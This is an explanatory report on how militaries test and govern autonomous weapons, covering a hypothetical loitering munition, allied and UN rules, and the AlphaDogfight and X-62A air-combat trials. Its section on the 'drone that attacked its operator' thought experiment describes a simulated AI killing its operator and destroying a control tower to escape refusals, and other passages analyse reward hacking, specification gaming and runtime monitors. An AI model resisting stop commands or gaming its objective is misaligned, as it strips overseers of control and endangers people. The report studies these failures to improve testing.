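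Before launch, the commander has to consider what the three unwanted flights might hit and whether the 57 useful ones justify that risk. The numbers would also change once the enemy learned the rule. If the munition always aborted when jammed, the enemy would try to jam all 100 flights and might need no other defence. Jamming a munition that carries on gains the enemy much less, although it still prevents a recall.

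The directive does not resolve this problem. It lists jamming among the causes of failure but also calls for weapons to carry out their missions. The Department of Defense's 2012 version contained a compromise for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed, such a weapon could still attack targets that an operator had already selected but could not select new ones. A weapon that did not follow this rule needed senior approval.

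The 2023 version drops that sentence, but this may change little in practice. A weapon meant to select its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review unless another exemption applies. Another change affects supervised defensive weapons more directly. According to Scharre, the old exemption required people to be with such a weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new one also covers weapons located elsewhere that defend a base over a network, and a remote crew may have no way to stop the weapon if the network fails.

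Developers can also restrict what a weapon may do when it loses its link. The munition with a radio might be allowed to attack any listed radar while the crew can reach it, but only the engagement radar at its mapped site if they lose contact. Jamming would then limit which targets the munition may attack without ending its mission.

Losing navigation is more serious than losing the link, because the monitor can no longer check the area limit. If the position error starts at 20 metres and grows by 1 metre per second without satellite signals, it reaches 500 metres after eight minutes. A radar that the munition calculates to be just outside the hospital's 500-metre zone could then be beside the hospital. The munition should therefore have stopped by that point, even though an enemy can exploit the rule.

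### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about an AI weapon resisting a stop command describes events that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. When the operator said no, the drone lost the chance to score, so it killed the operator. After trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

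Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in simulation or in reality. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running any such simulation, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

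The story therefore does not show how any real drone behaves, but arithmetic shows why its scoring rule is dangerous. Suppose a destroyed site earns 10 points and the operator refuses 30 per cent of attacks. A drone that always obeys would average 7 points per attack, while one that could prevent the refusals would average 10. Training would therefore favour any method of preventing them that lost fewer than 3 points per attack. Deducting 50 points for killing the operator would stop training from favouring that method, but the drone would still gain an average of 3 points per attack by destroying the tower.

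An abort command should therefore not reduce a learning system's reward. One solution is to award the full 10 points when the drone obeys a refusal, so that it averages 10 with or without an operator who can say no. The amounts have to match, because if obeying a refusal earned 12 points, training would favour provoking refusals, for example by aiming at hospitals. But when they match, the drone can no longer learn from its score which targets the operator would refuse, so it has to learn this in another part of the training.

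The other solution is to put the decision outside the learned software. The War Zone asked why the supposed drone would only lose points for attacking its own side when a geofence or a separate kill switch could have prevented the attack. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar choice in reinforcement learning, where developers can either change what the system maximises or put a filter, often called a shield, between the system and its actions. If a separate check released the weapon only after a valid "yes", the drone would gain nothing by destroying the tower, because the weapon would stay locked without a reply.

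However, a jammer can defeat a weapon that stops when its link fails. If developers want the weapon to keep attacking after it loses the link, cutting the link can increase its score, so they need to take particular care in how they score a stop. The Department of Defense's guide lists the general problem among its safety challenges as "perverse instantiation", in which an AI system causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. The guide also tells programme offices to ensure that a system cannot subvert an authorised human command.

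A less dramatic form of the same fault could affect the munition even with no operator or tower involved. Suppose it earns one point for destroying a real radar and none for self-destructing when its time runs out. In the last minute, it finds an emitter with a 20 per cent chance of being a real radar. Ignoring misses, attacking earns 0.2 points on average and self-destructing earns none, so training favours attacking.

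If the developers deduct 9 points for each wrong target, an attack on an emitter with probability *p* of being a real radar is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.9, so stopping is better whenever *p* is lower. To look for the fault, testers can group attacks by the minute they began and check whether the share of wrong targets rises as the deadline approaches.

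## How do allied militaries do it?

The Pentagon's rules do not expressly make anyone responsible for comparing the goal in a weapon's software with the military need it is meant to serve. Britain, France, Australia and NATO have published rules or principles that might close this gap. The questions that matter for the loitering munition are who defines success, how people limit its use of force, and what its developers must show before a crew launches it.

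### Britain's risk owners

Britain has published the most detailed rules of the four. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers defence projects that use AI, from personnel software to weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended good practice.

No single official defines success. The people who commission a system write its requirements, and the ministry recommends that they state both what the AI has to do and how well it has to do it. A risk owner, the official who answers for a particular risk, must then judge whether the evidence is adequate and keep judging it throughout the system's life. JSP 936 contains no scale of dependability. It requires confidence in the system to match how much users rely on it, a standard that leaves about as much room for judgement as the Pentagon's "sufficient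 confidence".

The United States requires senior approval for whole categories of autonomous weapon, whereas Britain rates the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who approves it. The defence ministry's second permanent under secretary, one of its top civil servants, approves uses with the highest ratings, though exceptional cases go to ministers. A body that oversees the whole department approves uses rated "major", and the individual service or command approves those rated "moderate" or "minor".

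Officials rate the risk that remains if every control works as intended, so a weapon with the wrong objective can still get a low rating. The munition's boundary, timer and hospital zone would all lower its risk rating, although none of them affects which radar it attacks. If the assessors never asked about the strike aircraft, they might rate the risk low enough that the service that wanted the munition could approve it.

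The British rules on limits resemble the American directive. A project must constrain the system's behaviour, and the constraints may concern area, time or function. The munition has all three kinds, in the 10 km box, the 30-minute timer and the library of radar signals.

Where AI replaces an existing method, the ministry accepts that a project may aim to show that the AI is "globally at least equivalent" to that method. In an invented example, crewed attacks go wrong in 21 raids out of 100. The missile battery survives in 20 of these, and the pilot hits a civilian radar in one. The munition goes wrong in only 17 raids out of 100, but it hits a civilian radar in five of them. JSP 936 does not explain whether a project may trade one kind of harm against another in this way.

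### From a requirement to a reward function

In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement down to the code. For the munition, a requirement on the whole system ("find and attack air-defence radars in the box") might lead to a software requirement ("rank the radars by type") and then to a detailed one ("if the engagement radar is transmitting, choose it"). A tester can then check the matching lines of code. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that with machine learning, engineers often can't trace a requirement as far as the detailed level, because a trained model has no line of code that specifies which radar comes first.

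The ministry requires developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet "the intent" of the software requirement. If developers had trained the munition by reinforcement learning, they would have to justify the rule of one point per emitter. Unlike the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI, JSP 936 expressly covers reinforcement learning in autonomous systems.

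The munition's score would partly fail this check. The requirement mentions radars, but the score counts every emitter, so it also rewards attacks on decoys. A cheap surveillance radar is still an air-defence radar, however, so the developers could replace "emitter" with "enemy radar" in the score and meet the intent of the requirement as written, while leaving the strike aircraft as exposed as before.

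Another rule comes closer to addressing the fault. It says developers should justify and document the measures of performance they use to optimise an AI design. For the munition, somebody would have to write down why every silenced radar is worth one point, and a reader who knew about the strike would probably object. But the rule is only a recommendation, and the guidance that follows it concentrates on overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly in the field. Checks for overfitting would not expose the munition's fault, since it would select cheap radars on new data too.

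### Counting the pilots as users

Under JSP 936, as in American practice, validation depends on what users need. Verification and validation must cover the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, including the edges. Testers must also show that the system behaves safely outside that range.

A footnote in the British directive defines users unusually broadly, to include people who "are affected by the system". Projects must identify users' needs and involve users in testing. The strike pilots are users by this definition because the munition's choices affect whether they survive, even though they are not part of the launch crew. A tester using the American definition of effectiveness can leave them out. Read literally, the British footnote also includes the enemy's radar crew, so somebody still has to decide whose needs the munition should meet.

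The ministry also recommends that testers report how far their tests covered "explicit and inferred requirements". An inferred requirement is one that nobody wrote down, such as leaving friendly radars alone. The recommendation is useful for finding omissions, but JSP 936 gives no method for inferring requirements.

These duties would still apply if Britain bought the munition from an American company. A responsible AI senior officer, who oversees the use of AI in one part of the ministry, must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. A good American test report would help, but the British project would also have to analyse any differences between the system the Americans tested and the one British crews would use.

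### How far British practice has got

The UK Ministry of Defence's cover note to JSP 936 describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. A year after JSP 936 was published, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described its work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage" and identified the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. By then, seventeen defence organisations had appointed responsible AI senior officers, but these officers do not develop, test or certify systems.

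Outside assessments agree that the hard part is producing evidence that the rules have been met. Cockburn and Farrow's June 2026 review of the directive identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the duty to monitor AI in service is not yet part of procurement practice. The ministry's toolkit for rating ethical risk is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree, an online resource for defence project teams. Outsiders therefore cannot check how officials would rate a weapon like the munition.

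Britain's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook with templates for this evidence. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that a "model card" records the purpose, performance and limits of one AI model, while a "system card" records the risks and surroundings of the whole system. A model card for the munition's radar recogniser could show excellent accuracy. The system card would be the natural place to record that strike aircraft following behind depend on one particular radar no longer transmitting.

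### Two kinds of autonomy in France

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion on lethal autonomy in April 2021. It rejected "fully autonomous" weapons, by which it meant weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits people set and can act without any commander having assessed the situation. It accepted, on certain conditions, "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and engage targets by themselves but only within a framework set by the military command.

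France would therefore classify the munition as only partially autonomous, because a commander assessed the situation before launch and the software cannot change the box. The Pentagon would classify the same munition as an autonomous weapon, so France's rejection of full autonomy rules out far fewer weapons than an American reader might assume.

The committee grouped its conditions under five headings: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. Commanders decide what the weapon is for and set its limits. The weapon must comply with the law, and the people who use it must have confidence in it. The committee's document is an ethics opinion and does not set pass marks for a trial.

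The French distinction also doesn't cover the munition's fault. It guards against a machine that rewrites its rules, but the easy-target design, which attacks a cheap radar on every sortie, follows a bad rule that people gave it.

### Australia's layers of control

In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a "system of control" that begins long before an attack. Its layers include law and policy, design, testing, legal review, training, limits on the weapon's use, rules of engagement and an evaluation after the attack. Under this system, a person does not have to approve each target. Even if nobody could recall a munition after launch, several groups of people would already have checked it and restricted its use.

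Layers add protection if they can fail independently. But if the designers, testers and trainers all work from a requirement that leaves out the strike aircraft, every layer will have the same omission. Reviewers are more likely to find it in the evaluation after use, because they will notice the lost aircraft, but by then the munition has already failed in combat.

Australia argued in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, a statement from its mission in Geneva, that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". That may be so, but a system can be controlled and predictable without being useful. The easy-target design stays within its set limits, and its behaviour is predictable after ten sorties, yet it does nothing to help the strike force.

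Australia has also tried to improve the legal review of these weapons. It held the first of a series of expert meetings on the subject in Sydney in March 2023. Experts from eight countries, including Britain and the United States, attended the second. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists an Australian paper on the meetings among governments' submissions to the UN talks.

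### NATO's use cases

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under reliability, the principle most relevant to testing, each application should have an explicit and well-defined use case, and NATO or its members should test it within that use case throughout its life. Governability includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

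The result of such a test would depend on the wording of the use case. The easy-target design would pass if the use case were "attack air-defence radars" and fail if it were "protect a strike from a missile battery". The principles do not specify who should choose the wording.

A common standard could settle some of these questions. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) offers practical advice from a NATO-linked air power centre but does not represent NATO policy.

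### The legal review of new weapons

Britain, France and Australia must also follow Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every possible misuse. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews, including the two that Directive 3000.09 adds for autonomous weapons.

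Lawyers reviewing an ordinary bomb can learn a good deal from its accuracy and blast size, because a person chooses the target. An autonomous munition chooses its own target, so they also need evidence about its choices. They might ask for trials with a civilian weather radar in the search area. If the munition attacked the radar because its score counted hits on any emitter, the review would have exposed a wrong objective.

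If the munition did not attack the weather radar in sixty trials, that would show only that such attacks happen less than about 5 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. The law does not set an error rate above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. The lawyers could limit their approval of the munition to certain settings, such as areas with no civilian radars.

The lawyers would have less reason to object to attacks on the enemy's surveillance radars, which are lawful targets. However, the military purpose of an attack does matter when judging whether it is proportionate. In the 60 trials described earlier, the easy-target design saved no aircraft. If officials told the lawyers that each attack would protect the strike, the lawyers would overestimate the military advantage and might accept more civilian harm than the munition's real performance justifies.

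A careful reviewer would therefore ask for evidence about the strike as well as the radars. Article 36 does not specify what evidence a state must collect or require the state to publish its review.

### The draft UN rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in dedicated UN meetings since 2014, according to SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a campaign group's primer. The main forum is a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The group worked from a draft that its chair revised repeatedly. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would apply to the munition as follows:

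| Matter | December 2025 draft | Effect on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator sets the target's parameters | The draft covers it, although the crew sets the box and the type of target |
| Scale | States should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Radars only, 30 minutes, a 10 km box and one warhead |
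| Changes during a mission | The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention | The software may not redraw the box |
| Stopping | People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Self-destruction is enough, so the munition needs no radio link |
| Testing | States should test and evaluate the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use | Simulated raids with decoys, civilian radars and a reacting enemy |
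| Updates | States should review changes that significantly affect target selection or expected effects | A review if the engagement radar's value rises from one point to three and this changes which radar the munition attacks |

Most of these provisions use "should", but the draft would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

The UN draft's provision on updates is stricter in one respect than the American Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a new point value may require only tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The draft calls for a review whenever a change significantly affects which targets the weapon selects. But the review would cover only whether the munition still complied with the laws of war, so a change that made the munition worse at protecting aircraft could pass.

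Testing under the draft is meant to help people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects. Good tests would show that the munition selects cheap radars over more expensive ones. The testers could then satisfy the draft by recording this as a limitation and briefing the launch crews, without anyone correcting the score. The commander would at least know not to rely on the munition for this mission.

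In a working paper for the group's final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed tighter limits on targets. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to objects that are military "by nature". Under this rule, the munition could attack a missile battery's engagement radar but not an airport radar that the enemy is using for air defence, because the airport radar is military only through its use. The rule would also make the munition's library of permitted signals easier to check, since it would contain only the signals of purpose-built military radars.

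### What governments agreed in 2026

The draft changed before the group adopted it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report from 7 July 2026 and a revision from 3 September, one day before the group adopted its final report by consensus. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December provisions therefore show what governments were negotiating, which may differ from what they finally accepted.

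The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the adopted report still covers human judgement and control. It also includes measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

Governments interpret "control" and "human judgement" differently. Türkiye said that the references to these terms set no new legal standard, according to a separate United Nations transcript. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

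Austria had asked the convention's review conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol, but the conference ended on 21 November without doing so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. They could still adopt it as a binding protocol at a later meeting, but only if no member objects. For now, no UN treaty written for autonomous weapons requires governments to test them.

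### Which regime comes closest?

| Regime | Who defines success | How people limit force | What developers or states should show before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Requirement writers, while risk owners judge the evidence | Constraints on area, time or function | The training method and data meet the intent of the requirement, and the AI meets its users' needs |
| France | The military command | A framework that the weapon cannot change | The weapon meets the ethics committee's five groups of conditions |
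| Australia | Nobody expressly; responsibility runs through several layers | Limits on use and rules of engagement | The weapon has passed testing and legal review |
| NATO | Whoever writes the use case | The use case, and the ability to switch the system off | The system is reliable within its use case |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Nobody expressly | Limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | People understand the weapon's limits and effects, and its use would be lawful |

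Britain comes closest to testing the objective itself. JSP 936 is the only one of these documents that calls for developers to justify what they optimise, and its compulsory rules also cover the training algorithm. An American operational test could still do better in practice if its planners included the strike aircraft, because testers would see the fault from the losses even if they had never seen the reward function.

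A British project would probably find the munition's fault if it followed every "should" and took the strike pilots' needs seriously, but it could approve the easy-target design if it followed only the "musts" and counted only the launch crew as users.

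## What happened when learned pilots were tested in the air?

Britain asks developers to justify what they optimise, but outsiders can rarely read a military system's reward function. Air combat is an exception. In 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software agents flew simulated F-16s against each other, and the runner-up later published each term of its reward function. DARPA then tested learned agents in a real jet under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme.

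### A contest with a simple score

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account of the contest from the organisers' side. The writers' employer, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the simulator and ran the events. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, trained agents for close-range fights between two aircraft. In the early rounds, these agents faced APL's own. The simplest APL agent, "Zombie", flew straight and level, and the most advanced had learned by fighting copies of itself. The final took place on 18–20 August 2020.

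Lockheed's team set out the scoring in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft simply lost health for as long as it was inside its opponent's gun zone, a cone two degrees wide that began 500 feet in front of the opponent's nose and ended at 3,000 feet. At a distance of *d* feet within that zone,

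damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

Aiming from closer range did more damage, at 1 unit per second from 500 feet but only 0.2 from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

The simulator modelled the F-16's flight in detail and accepted commands 50 times a second, but the information it gave the agents was much less realistic. Each agent received its opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and health, with no sensor noise. The only other aircraft was always an enemy.

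Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Its agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign "Banger", who flew wearing a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when two fighters first meet. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight. Lockheed's agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0.

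DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success in the final to aggressive, highly accurate gun attacks from the front. Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the agent's aim "superhuman" (Aviation Today, 2020). But he also pointed out that no pilot in a real fight has perfect information about both aircraft.

### Lockheed's reward function, term by term

The contest's own score gave an untrained agent very little to learn from, because the agent might never aim its nose within a degree of its opponent and so never earn a point. Lockheed's team used reward shaping, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for steps that usually lead to success.

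The system used three separately trained policies, each a set of learned responses. "Control Zone" maneuvered to get behind the opponent and stay there, while "Aggressive Shooter" and "Conservative Shooter" focused on gun attacks. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among them ten times a second.

Two angles determine much of the reward. The track angle is how far the agent's nose points away from its opponent. The adverse angle is the agent's position around its opponent, from 0 degrees directly behind the tail to 180 degrees directly in front of the nose.

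| Term | Effect on the score at each step | Policies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | About +1 for aiming at the opponent from directly behind; about −1 for meeting it nose to nose | Control Zone |
| Closure | Rewards gaining on the opponent from behind, and penalises letting the opponent do so | Control Zone |
| Too close | Costs up to 2 points for crowding the opponent from behind, to prevent overshooting | Control Zone |
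| Track angle | Costs up to 1 point for pointing away from the opponent | Both shooters and the selector |
| Own gun attack | Earns up to 3 points, nearly 4 for the Aggressive Shooter and 5 for the selector | All four |
| Opponent's gun attack | A penalty for being in the opponent's sights | All four |
| Floor | Costs up to 4 points, starting at around 1,300 feet | All four |

Two of the paper's formulas contradict Lockheed's descriptions of them, evidently because of misprints. As printed, they would reward the agent for being in its opponent's sights and penalise it for staying more than 800 feet behind. A reviewer who checked only the paper would be assessing a different objective from the one apparently used to train the agent.

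The relative-position term includes a preference for attacking from behind, which fighter pilots helped to design. The shooters' reward has no such term. An agent that points straight at its opponent receives no track-angle penalty, whether it is behind the opponent or in front of it. Pope and colleagues write that, because the adverse angle is missing, the shooters "learn to attack from all sides, including head on".

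During development, the selector also lost its preference for attacking from behind. Its first six versions were penalised for being anywhere but behind the opponent. In the seventh, the team replaced that penalty with the track-angle term, which does not depend on which side the attack comes from. Over 300 test fights against three standard opponents, the margin of wins over losses rose from 95 to 111. The seventh version also had a third policy to choose from, so the new term may not explain the whole rise. Lockheed picked the version it entered in the final for its margin of 134, and this measure never gave the team a reason to restore the earlier preference.

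### Why head-on attacks paid

Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at 400 knots each. They close at about 1,350 feet per second and cross the gun zone, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in 1.85 seconds. An agent that holds perfect aim throughout inflicts

1,250 / 1,350 = 0.93 units of damage

The same agent would need 2.3 seconds of steady aim to do as much from 2,000 feet behind its opponent, and it would first have to get into that position while the opponent tried to stop it.

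A head-on attack also exposes the attacker, but not necessarily as much as the opponent. An agent that approaches from five degrees off its opponent's nose and turns to aim has the opponent in its gun zone while staying outside the opponent's. With exact information and 50 corrections a second, an agent can exploit that difference better than a person can. Heron's agent frequently got the first shot from in front at 3,000 feet or less, according to Aviation Today (October 2020). Heron's reward function does not appear to be public, but the agent fought under the same contest score, which also did not depend on direction.

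Human pilots in training may not attack this way. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), the training rules in force during the final, measures a target's "aspect" from its tail, as Lockheed measured the adverse angle. The rules differ from the contest on three points:

| Matter | Air Force training rule | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Gun attacks from the front | Stop if the aspect exceeds 135 degrees within 9,000 feet | Same damage from every direction |
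| Distance between aircraft | Normally at least 500 feet | No damage inside 500 feet, but no penalty for being there |
| Minimum altitude | 5,000 feet above the ground for unlimited manoeuvring | 1,000 feet |

The gun rule appears under "Separation of Aircraft", so it is evidently meant to prevent collisions. At the closing speed in the example, a pilot who keeps aiming until the jets are 1,000 feet apart has less than 0.4 seconds before breaking the 500-foot limit.

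The simulator already supplied everything needed to apply the gun rule, so a developer could have set the reward for a gun attack to zero whenever the adverse angle exceeded 135 degrees. The agents attacked head-on because the score left out the rule, much as the loitering munition attacks cheap radars because its programming doesn't specify which radar matters.

### Was the contest score wrong?

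DARPA asked whether software could learn to fight at close range, and under the written rules it clearly could. A head-on shot may also be a sensible tactic in war, because a pilot who keeps clear may give an advantage to an enemy who can shoot forwards. The U.S. Navy training manual *Air Combat Maneuvering* describes the 500-foot bubble as a training safety rule and tells pilots to consider what weapons a real adversary has.

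A real attacking aircraft can collide with its target or fly into the debris. In the contest, aircraft lost health only from gun damage or flying too low, so an agent had no incentive to avoid collisions. The agent's accuracy also depended on information that no real sensor provides.

The contest prepared for ACE, which aimed to build pilots' trust in software that would fly alongside them. The score was misspecified for that purpose, because a wingman that attacks head-on in every exercise would be dangerous to train with, no matter how many fights it won.

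People could see this from the fights but not from the win count, which counted a head-on kill and a patient attack from behind as one win each. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of Lockheed's policies and helped adjust their rewards, but they were preparing an agent for a contest that allowed head-on attacks. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage unintended behaviour, but here Lockheed's shaping had given the Control Zone policy a human preference that the contest's basic score left out.

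When Lockheed's engineers compared repeated runs, they found that identical networks gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. These differences, repeated 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting the extra decimal places from the inputs and outputs. This is a reason to test an autonomous weapon on the processor it will carry in the field.

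### Adding the rules before flight

ACE's test aircraft, the X-62A, is a heavily modified F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Aerospace America, the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI supplied agents for it, and APL supplied another as a benchmark.

Defense News (2024) reported that the simulated pilots of 2020 had not trained on combat training rules or on the structural limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that developers added the structural limits before the first live flights. The agents then learned through what officials called "billions" of simulations, which rewarded right actions and corrected wrong ones.

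That description leaves out the part that matters most for judging the objective. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have published the reward terms for the X-62A agents, so outsiders cannot tell how the rules entered the score. Lockheed's numbers from 2020 show why the method matters. Its selector earned up to 5 points per step for a gun attack:

- If developers give no points for head-on attacks, the agent has no direct reason to seek them, but it may still fly dangerously close on the way to a better position.
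- If they deduct 3 points, a head-on attack still earns up to 2, and training continues to favour it. The deduction has to exceed 5 points, or more if the attack also helps to win the fight.
- If they leave the score alone and block head-on attacks with separate software, the agent may keep attempting them and waste the fight.

The X-62A also had safeguards outside the learned software. At least one safety pilot was always aboard. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the jet's "safety trip" system let a team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems.

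Guardrails, a later runtime assurance monitor, flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. When necessary, the software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. These tests are good evidence that the monitor works, but a person was flying, and a learned agent could push against a limit in ways that a test pilot would not think to try.

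### From simulation to a crewed opponent

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated adversaries and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported some differences between the flight and simulation results. Counting wins in a simulator could not have revealed those differences, which is a good reason to start flight tests early.

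Across 21 flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight for the next morning. Sometimes they loaded new software after the jet had taken off.

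During two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Its agents flew defensively at first, which let the team build confidence in their safety, and then attacked. Some fights started head-to-head, and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other and made nose-to-nose passes. Defense News reported that two pilots in the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents to compare them, but never had to take over.

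DARPA reported that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). This is a much better result than the 2020 contest could have produced, because it concerns how the agents fought and not only whether they won. But DARPA does not appear to have published the norms, the smallest margins by which the agents met them, or how often any safety software intervened.

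The small number of flights also limits what the clean record can show. Even if all 21 had tested one unchanged agent, they would rule out only a takeover rate above about 13 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence. But the engineers kept retraining the software and the pilots kept switching agents, so no single version built up a record that long. Updates let the team fix faults quickly, but each one makes the earlier flights weaker evidence about the current software. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft under machine-learning control.

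Officials refused to disclose who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely in air combat. The encounters achieved this. The public record does not show whether the agents fought well, or whether any attempted a gun attack from the front during those nose-to-nose passes.

On 3 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while its agents reacted to a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to FlightGlobal. A flight like this may raise confidence in the programme, but it adds only one sortie to the safety record.

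### What a simulated gun leaves untested

Air Force rules normally require crews to unload the gun or make it safe before they simulate a gun attack. The "kill" is therefore calculated from where each aircraft was pointing. This is a good test of flying and aiming, but it omits most of the decisions that make force lawful or useful.

The largest omission is the choice of target. In a fight between two aircraft, the agent has only one possible target, and the organisers have already decided that it is hostile. There is no airliner or friendly jet to shoot down, so the test will record no attacks on the wrong aircraft, even if the agent's objective is "point the gun at any aircraft". Adding a friendly jet to the simulation would quickly expose that objective.

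The agents also did not have to deal with jamming or an ambiguous radar return, either of which could make a good pilot hold fire. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force drone test pilot, notes that the X-62A's tests lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries. It adds that the preparations gave ACE's teams a fixed task and fixed information to work with.

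AlphaDogfight's scoring also gave agents no reason to break off a fight, because an agent that let a beaten opponent leave would at best earn a draw. A real mission may require letting the opponent go because it is heading home, fuel is short or the fight is moving towards a border.

The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), the training rules issued before the encounters with the crewed F-16, requires pilots in a practice fight to stop all tactical manoeuvring on a call of "knock it off". They must each acknowledge by call sign, separate, and get verbal clearance before starting again. The X-62A had pilots aboard who could answer such a call, but an uncrewed jet would need software or a remote operator to do it. To check that this works, testers would have to make the call in the middle of an attack that the agent is about to win.

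The training rules can also cause problems in war. An agent that has learned never to shoot from the front may not fire back at a real enemy who does, while an agent without the rule is unsafe in exercises. Developers could train a separate agent for each setting or build one agent with a rule that can be switched on and off. Either way, somebody must decide which rules apply to each flight, and testers must check that the agent follows them.

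### Drone wingmen in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force is now testing autonomy on collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests in October 2025. Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, reported that the company emphasised that the jet had flown semi-autonomously. General Atomics' rival FQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters by September 2026, although Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, wrote that real teaming trials were still to come.

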